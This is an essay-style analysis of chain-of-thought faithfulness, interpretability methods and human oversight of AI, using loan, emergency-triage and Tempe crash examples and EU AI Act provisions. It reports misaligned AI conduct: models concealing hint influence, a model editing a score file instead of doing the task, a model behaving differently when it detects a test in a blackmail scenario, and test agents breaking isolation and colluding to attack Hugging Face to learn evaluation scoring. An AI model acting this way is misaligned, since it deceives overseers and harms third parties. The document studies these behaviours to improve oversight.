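A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, and computes each new piece from all the text so far. If the officer sees the refusal and then asks why, the model writes its reason after its answer, so the reason can't have affected the answer. It may still be correct, but it needs checking like any other post hoc explanation. A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a question before answering it. The model computes its answer partly from this text, so the reasons in it can affect the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this helps the models solve hard problems.

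Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that build chains of thought into their models or data also present them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so.

But the model computes its answer from the application as well as from its written reasoning, so the postcode can affect the decision without appearing in the reasoning. The model may already be likely to give a particular answer before the reasoning starts. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring one option, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifiers could predict whether it would justify the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

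The officer may see only a summary of the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), that is all OpenAI's reasoning models give users. Li, Ma and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that a summary can leave out hesitation and self-correction, and so make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

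### The hint test

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer. For example, when they added a suggested answer to a question, models often moved towards it while giving other reasons. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and asks why anyone would have expected that picture to be true.

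Most later studies use a version of the same test:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, they count the hint as having influenced the model.
4. In those cases only, they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

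The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, using six kinds of hint on questions from a broad set of academic subjects and from graduate-level science. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length was not a sign of candour. Training the models to answer correctly raised the rates a little before the improvement levelled off. When training instead led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

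Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key to only 35.5% for statements that the model had chosen the same answer before.

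These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and his definition of acknowledging a hint was broader. A second scoring method raised his overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same answers. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer. Chua and Evans, for instance, found a rate of only 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model, compared with R1's 59%, which suggests that reasoning models are more faithful in this respect.

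Young also searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement. That goes further than the evidence, because the models were asked for a single option, and there is little reason to discuss a hint in a short answer. The gap still matters to a loan officer who sees only the final answer.

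Hints in these studies usually point to a wrong answer, but a hidden influence can also lead to a right one. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. As with the asthma rule, an accuracy test might not reveal such an influence.

### Tests without a planted hint

The hint test checks only whether the reasoning leaves out one cause the researchers planted. Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four that Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed. They had a model answer without its reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

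*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one sentence at a time from a model's stated reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". That may be too harsh. If an applicant has enormous debts and no income, a model could depend on both facts and still refuse her when either sentence is removed. Some models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, depended much more on their reasoning steps.

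Models also give unfaithful reasons for ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give the same answer to two opposite questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pair suggests that something other than the stated arguments led to the "yes". Reasoning models also did this, but less often.

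Another approach is to ask whether a model's explanation helps anyone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would conclude about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much the explanation helped by

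gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the second model is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of its errors, a gain of 0.25. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Every model's explanations helped on average, but 5% to 15% of them were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them.

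This is close to the test that would show whether the loan officer understands the bank's program, but here models made the predictions. A busy officer might learn less from the same explanations.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves by picking a cause that sounds plausible, much as a bystander would.

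If so, a person's own account may be no better than the bystander's. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models by asking other models that had given the same answer to explain it. The original model's explanation was the better guide to its later behaviour, even when the other models were more capable. This doesn't prove that the model introspected, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says such explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. A model that tends to give weight to age, for example, might also tend to write about age without introspecting. But its explanation would still give the reader information that an outsider's would not.

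People trust each other's stated reasons despite findings like Nisbett and Wilson's, and this is often sensible. When a loan officer says she refuses applicants whose debts exceed half their income, she describes her past decisions and tells her colleagues what to expect. The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued that people's claims about their own minds are reliable partly because people then act in ways that make those claims true. Even if the officer was wrong about why she refused the last applicant, stating the rule gives her a reason to follow it with the next one, and her manager can complain if she doesn't.

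A language model is a poor match for this officer in several ways. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model's answers and explanations can both vary when someone repeats an identical request. Developers can reduce this variation with a simple setting, but repeating a reason is less important than acting on it. *Position* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness as a kind of consistency. Researchers change the factor described as decisive in the model's reasoning, present the model with this new case, and check whether it behaves as its reasoning implies. The paper suggests that developers could also train models to pass this test.

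Current models sometimes give reasons that they plainly don't follow in a similar case. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. If a person did this, her friends could point out the contradiction, and she would have to give up the principle or one of her choices. The model answered each version separately, so its first explanation didn't constrain its second answer.

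The model also faces no penalty for giving a false reason. An officer who keeps misleading her manager may lose her job, but only the bank or the developer can be held responsible for the model. However, a model's false reasons are easier to detect. The bank can submit the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, and the earlier attempts won't affect the later results. An officer would remember them and might become more careful. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not have chosen again with no memory of their first choice.

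### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also compare a model's words with what happens inside it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic gave Claude a hard maths problem with an incorrect hint and found evidence in the model's internal activity that it was making up an argument to agree with the hint.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a newer method called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that word later. Researchers can then see which of these patterns are active, even if the model never writes the words.

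One experiment gave a model the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completed with "8". To do this, the model had to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to the number of legs, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers used the lens and saw the pattern for "spider" become active partway through the computation. To test whether the pattern affected the answer, they replaced it with the pattern for "ant" and let the computation continue. The model then answered "6", which is good evidence that it had used "spider" as a step towards its original answer.

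Anthropic also used the lens while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers. This is weaker evidence than the spider experiment because "manipulation" can mean deceit, but programmers also use it for any processing of data, and Anthropic's account includes no test that swapped this pattern to see what it did. The altered file alone was also enough to show that something was wrong.

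In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never threatened blackmail. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it wrote anything, and when the researchers switched off such patterns, the model sometimes did make the threat. Switching them off may also have disturbed other things. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who relies on test results, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave worse with a real executive.

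The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single words or parts of words, and Anthropic calls it an imperfect method. The patterns it detects make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Removing them left the model unable to do most multi-step reasoning, but it still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A quick decision to approve or refuse a loan might therefore not depend on these patterns at all, so the lens could miss the effect of an applicant's postcode on the decision.

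Examining a model's internal activity also has limits. Li and colleagues studied a model that changed its answers when a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. In seven analyses, they copied internal activity from runs without the expert into runs with the expert, but found no place where this reliably restored the original answer. The influence may be spread across the network, or their methods may have been too weak. Such checks also require access to the model's internal activity, which a bank that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have.

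### Why partly faithful reasoning is still useful

A chain of thought can be useful without reporting every cause of an answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests treating it as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. Someone who can't do a long multiplication in her head has to write down the intermediate steps, so her notes reveal a lot about her method even if she didn't mean to explain it.

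METR tested whether AI models' stated reasons were their real ones by giving them maths problems that were too hard for them, each with a clue to the answer. A model that got the answer right had almost certainly used the clue. Some clues were simple, while others took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

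METR then gave the reasoning to another model, which didn't see the clue and had to decide whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on very simple clues, which often weren't openly acknowledged in the reasoning.

These rates are less impressive when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a company checks 100,000 runs, 100 of which involve behaviour it wants to catch. At METR's rates, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 3,800 of the other runs, so only about one flagged run in 39 would involve the behaviour. The check could still be worthwhile, because people would examine fewer than 4,000 runs instead of 100,000. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, and behaviour that arises without such a prompt may leave fewer traces.

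The scratchpad argument applies best to behaviour that needs a lot of reasoning, such as a complicated fraud, and much less to a bias that takes one step, such as refusing applicants because of their postcode.

This use of a chain of thought depends on monitorability. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable if a particular monitor, given the reasoning or the answer, can detect it better than a simple baseline on new cases. Faithful reasoning doesn't guarantee this, because the monitor may not be good enough to judge what it reads. In one of their studies, three AI judges assessed another model's analyses of security flaws in code, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. They gave the right overall verdict 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. In one case, all three accepted a coherent account of a flaw, but human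 reviewers rejected the account as technically wrong.

In the study of expert endorsements, an AI monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answers. The monitor's success therefore didn't show that the reasoning was faithful, or even that classifying the cases required it. Li and colleagues apply this to a university that uses the model as a tutor. The university could use the monitor to flag answers that a false appeal to authority had changed, at least in similar cases, but it couldn't justifiably show students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

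A chain of thought can also suggest what to fix. A reader of Schliesser's essay on opacity describes testing a content filter that let through romantic scenes she thought it might block. According to its chain of thought, the scenes were romantic, but the instructions covered only explicit sex. That might not have been the real reason, but she could easily check by rewriting the instructions and running the filter again.

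It is uncertain how long people will be able to use chains of thought in this way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in internal states instead of words would be harder to monitor. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through some of the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that this design alarmed several AI safety experts, mainly because they expect other companies to take the technique further, until models reason in steps that nobody can read.

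## What this means for design and human oversight

Suppose a hospital buys a program to triage patients in its emergency department. A nurse enters each patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the program assigns the patient to a queue. Red patients see a doctor immediately, amber patients within an hour, and green patients when a doctor is free, which may take four hours. A 70-year-old woman arrives with stomach pain. She is bleeding internally, which would normally make her heart race, but she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart. Her pulse is 74, and the program puts her in the green queue.

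### Four ways to design the triage system

If a good record is enough to warrant reliance, the designer should tell the hospital which kinds of patients the program can sort and how often it gets each kind wrong. The nurse would know to sort patients on beta-blockers herself only if testers had thought to look at them separately. The hospital also has to keep the record current, for example by having a senior nurse re-examine every tenth green patient. If 60 patients a day join the green queue, the senior nurse will see 300 of them in fifty days. By the calculation used earlier for mammograms, finding no mistakes would show with 95% confidence that the program misplaces fewer than 1% of green patients, which could still mean about one patient every two days.

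If reliance needs an explanation, the screen should show the main reason for each decision. "Green, mainly because of normal pulse" would be enough for a nurse to question the rating if she had noticed the beta-blockers in the woman's handbag, because a normal pulse means little in someone taking them. "Low overall risk" would give her nothing to check. In experiments, explanations have often made people accept bad advice along with good, so the designer would have to test whether this one helps nurses find mistakes.

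If trust can only be placed in people, the hospital should name a doctor who answers for the program. She should be able to explain on what basis it sorts patients, as Koskinen asks of people who vouch for scientific tools, and have the authority to switch it off. She should also decide beforehand how many seriously ill patients may have to wait to keep the red queue short. Putting the doctor's name on the screen probably won't get the woman treated sooner tonight, but the nurse can report the mistake to someone who has to act on it before the next patient on beta-blockers arrives.

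Danks's view calls for a program whose behavior staff can predict. Suppose a bus crash brings in forty injured people. Experienced nurses would reserve the red queue for the worst cases, because the doctors can't see twenty people immediately. The nurse needs to know whether the program would do this too, and she can't learn that by watching it on quiet evenings. The designer could give the program a few priorities that staff can learn, such as moving patients to a more urgent queue whenever its assessment is uncertain. A nurse who knew how heavily the program relied on pulse would have been wary of its decision about the woman, even with no explanation on the screen. This design could make the program somewhat less accurate if it has to ignore useful patterns that staff would never anticipate.

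A hospital can combine these designs. The tested list seems the best place to start because it takes the least nursing time per patient. But the program will also make mistakes that aren't on any list, and somebody has to catch them.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of human oversight is to reduce risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has four things:

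- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role, which here means wanting to reduce risk while giving other people's interests their due.

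The triage nurse could lack any of these. A button that moves patients to the red queue gives her no causal power if the doctors ignore that queue. She lacks epistemic access if she doesn't know which tablets the woman takes. By the eleventh hour of a night shift, she may be too tired to keep her attention on the screen. And if the hospital judges her by how quickly the queues move, she has a reason to leave patients where the program put them.

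Sterz and colleagues note that requiring overseers to justify their decisions may make them more careful, but may also discourage them from overriding the system. If the nurse has to file a report every time she disagrees with the program, she may not act on a vague feeling that the woman looks ill. Training that exposes overseers to real system errors seems more promising. So does asking for the nurse's own judgement before showing her the program's, though being forced to think first can make people less willing to accept the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on research on work design to argue that overseers are more likely to have fitting intentions if their job is motivating and satisfying.

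According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. By this standard, if the hospital hides the woman's prescriptions and gives the nurse twenty seconds per patient, the nurse can't oversee the program effectively and isn't to blame for missing the bleeding.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep words such as "sufficient" vague in the definition, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of oversight. The hospital can use the four conditions to see what its nurses lack, but it needs evidence from actual nurses to know whether anyone could provide what is missing.

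### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks this evidence is mostly discouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". The hospital could easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by having a nurse click "accept" for every patient.

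Green argues that people do poorly even when they have real discretion. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from the advice of programs that estimate a defendant's risk, they often do so to detain people the program recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green mentions one exception, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their program's errors.

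He thinks the problem goes deeper than poor training. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He argues that judging whether a prediction is good is harder than making one. This is most convincing when the person and the program have the same information, like a judge and a risk program that both work from a defendant's file. It is less so at the triage desk, where the nurse can see that the woman is pale and the program doesn't have that information. Finding a mistake is sometimes much easier than doing the whole task, as with the maze that people could check by following a line.

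Green also argues that oversight policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a court allowed judges to consult the risk program COMPAS as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green points out that there is no reason to use a risk score if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

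Overseers can also be blamed for decisions made above them. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

Green wants a public body to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. His proposal is compatible with what Sterz and colleagues say, since it makes the public body prove that its overseers meet the conditions. The hospital could run simulated shifts in which the program misplaces forty patients, and count how many the nurses move. If they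 move only five, the hospital shouldn't describe them as a safeguard.

### How vigilance failed in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last few seconds. This timeline follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

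| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects something in the road | Has just looked down towards her phone |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, with Herzberg in plain view | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.02 | Is about to hit Herzberg at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

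The car's software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber delayed emergency braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over if the danger was real. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which was enough to prevent the crash.

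The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of it looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less because it usually works. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. People are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail, so improving the car made the operator's job harder.

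Uber's safety driver had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, since the wheel and brake worked. She could have gained the knowledge she needed by looking up. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, which they count as a loss of self-control. The video also suggests that her intentions no longer suited the job. Uber could have noticed either problem, since it had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut back to a single safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two.

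Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Tests suggest this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and Uber later changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run. The hospital could keep a similar backup, such as an old rule that anyone with very low blood pressure sees a doctor immediately, whatever the program decides. The rule still applies when the nurse is tired, though it would also miss a patient whose blood pressure hasn't fallen yet.

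### What European law requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classed as high-risk to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them, such as hospitals, to interpret their output and use them properly. The instructions must cover each system's accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could be dangerous. Much of this information describes the conditions in which the system has been tested and can be used, but the duty to make output interpretable also draws on the view that people need an explanation to rely on a system.

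Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. These requirements depend on a well-informed person being able to tell when to step in, which Green disputes. Being aware of the bias may not help much either. Green cites research in which it persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machine.

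Sterz and colleagues find gaps in Article 14. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or lack of motivation, which can do as much harm. It contains almost nothing on fitting intentions. It also covers the system's output but not its input, although the most useful thing for the triage nurse to know is that the program never receives a list of the patient's tablets.

Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects the patient, and she thinks it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the hospital for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This resembles Vredenburgh's argument that institutions owe people reasons. It does little to show whether the nurse should have relied on the program, since the patient can ask only after the decision. None of the three articles requires a system to behave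 in ways staff can easily anticipate, though understanding its capacities and limits would help them somewhat.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them that July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that safety law already covers, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Act lists emergency triage among the stand-alone uses, which points to December 2027. But a triage program may count as a medical device, and the National Law Review includes medical devices among the products with the later date.

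The start date for Article 86 is less clear. Under Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, the postponement covers the sections that include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the general date of August 2026 seems to apply to it. But the EU also postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so the woman probably can't use her right to an explanation until those rules take effect.

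### Agents that nobody watches step by step

Suppose the hospital goes further and lets an AI agent run the waiting room overnight. The agent orders blood tests, moves patients between queues as results come in, and takes hundreds of actions before morning. If the nurse had to approve each one, she would have no time for patients, and she would soon approve them without reading them.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

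The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, OpenAI did not establish until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, it could have stopped them but did not know it needed to. Reading everything would hardly have been practical, since one person spending ten seconds per item would have needed almost five working weeks.

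In hindsight, the agents' aim is easy to understand, since people taking a test also like to know how it is marked. Someone who knew how strongly the agents' behaviour depended on their scores might have expected them to look for the scoring method, though probably not at another company. Understanding-based trust would therefore have given OpenAI a reason to be cautious, but would not have let it predict what the agents did. OpenAI also relied on the agents' isolation, which it could have tested without predicting their aims.

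### What to check before delegating

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that people who delegate work to agents need more than the chance to approve it. He distinguishes words that get someone to act from words that help someone understand. An agent's report can seem to explain its work while serving only to win approval. For example, a programming agent may report that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. It could add that the older version referred to a part of the program that no longer exists. The programmer learns more from this because she can check it, and because the reason would have favored the older version if that version had been right.

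Lumbroso proposes that an agent should record, with every consequential choice, what would have changed it, so that an outsider can predict what the agent would do in a different case and test the prediction. Suppose the hospital's agent moves the woman with stomach pain from amber to green and records: "Blood count normal. Would have stayed amber below 100 grams of haemoglobin per litre." A doctor can give the agent the same case with a count below 100 and see whether it keeps the woman at amber. She may also notice at once that the condition is a bad one, because the blood count can stay normal for hours after bleeding starts.

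This is similar to faithfulness tests that change the factor given as decisive in a language model's explanation, but Lumbroso asks only whether the agent's record predicts its behaviour and makes no claim about what goes on inside it. He also distinguishes between reasons a person can read, reasons she can challenge and reasons she can verify. When agents built a mobile app for him in a programming language he didn't need to read, he could verify that each feature did what he wanted, but he could only read and challenge their reasons for how they had written the code.

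Such reasons matter more when agents supervise other agents. An agent judged only by its supervisor's approval learns what the supervisor will accept, which may differ from what the task requires. With several layers of supervisors, these differences can add up without the person at the top noticing. If the original reasons are still on record, that person can check them directly instead of relying on every agent in between.

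Lumbroso's evidence is thin, as he says himself. His main examples are three of his own projects, and he doesn't compare them with projects run differently. The proposal also works only for the choices an agent records. If the hospital's agent explains two hundred changes to the queues but leaves out the blood tests it cancelled, a doctor could check every entry and still miss the cancellations. The hospital would need a separate log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

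Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask what a system must provide at the moment someone relies on one of its outputs. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions, all of which they consider necessary:

- *Epistemic humility* means showing people the limits of the system's competence and what to do about them. The system should keep this up when a user pushes for a confident answer.
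- *Epistemic access* means that people can see what evidence supports a claim, judge how well it does so, and challenge the result.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice* means treating users and the people affected as credible sources, and not discounting what they know.

If the triage system were a chatbot that interviewed patients, it would meet the humility condition by alerting the nurse that information about the woman's medication was missing and that the nurse should ask about it. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes wouldn't count. The injustice condition would matter if the woman insisted that this pain was unlike any she had felt before, and the chatbot gave her account less weight than a younger patient's.

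The three conditions are probably not all necessary. People rely on thermometers, which don't listen to anyone, and Baron would say that people can rely on his alien recipe device without being able to inspect its reasons. Karnatak and colleagues can answer the thermometer example because their account covers only systems whose outputs shape what people believe and how they reason. Against Baron, they would have to show that a very good record is never enough by itself to justify relying on a system. The conditions are more convincing as a list of what a doctor or nurse needs when the system's record doesn't settle a particular case. Karnatak and colleagues don't offer a way to measure the conditions, so the hospital would have to decide how much access is enough.

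### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Few nurses or patients will examine a triage program as closely as a specialist could. An outside auditor can test it on thousands of unusual patients, compare hospitals, and demand records that no user could see. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, METR examined what OpenAI's agents had done and published its findings. An auditor could also check the people operating a system. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before allowing tests on public roads.

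AI companies have recently promised more outside scrutiny. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that includes outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. As of early October, these promises are only weeks old and have hardly any track record.

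Sterz and colleagues say that their definition can apply to many roles besides the overseer's, and it works well for judging an embedded evaluator. She needs the power to delay a release, or at least to publish a warning. She needs access to the relevant models and incident records, not only those the company selects, and enough time and independence to follow up what she finds. Her intentions may suffer if the company pays her and can end her contract. Working inside a company gives her better access than an ordinary auditor has, but it may also make it harder for her to embarrass people she works with every day.

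An audit also covers only what the auditors think to examine. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that research on trustworthiness often focuses on technical qualities such as robustness and neglects the social setting. An auditor with the same focus might test the triage program thoroughly without learning that the hospital's doctors ignore the nurse's button.

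For many questions, a good audit can still replace the user's own understanding. The nurse doesn't need to know how the program weighs pulse against age if an independent auditor has shown that it does so safely for patients like hers. She needs to know what the audit covered and whether the program has changed since. If the auditor finds that the program fails for people on beta-blockers, a one-line warning on her screen would be enough to protect the next such patient, as long as she finds out which medicines the patient takes.
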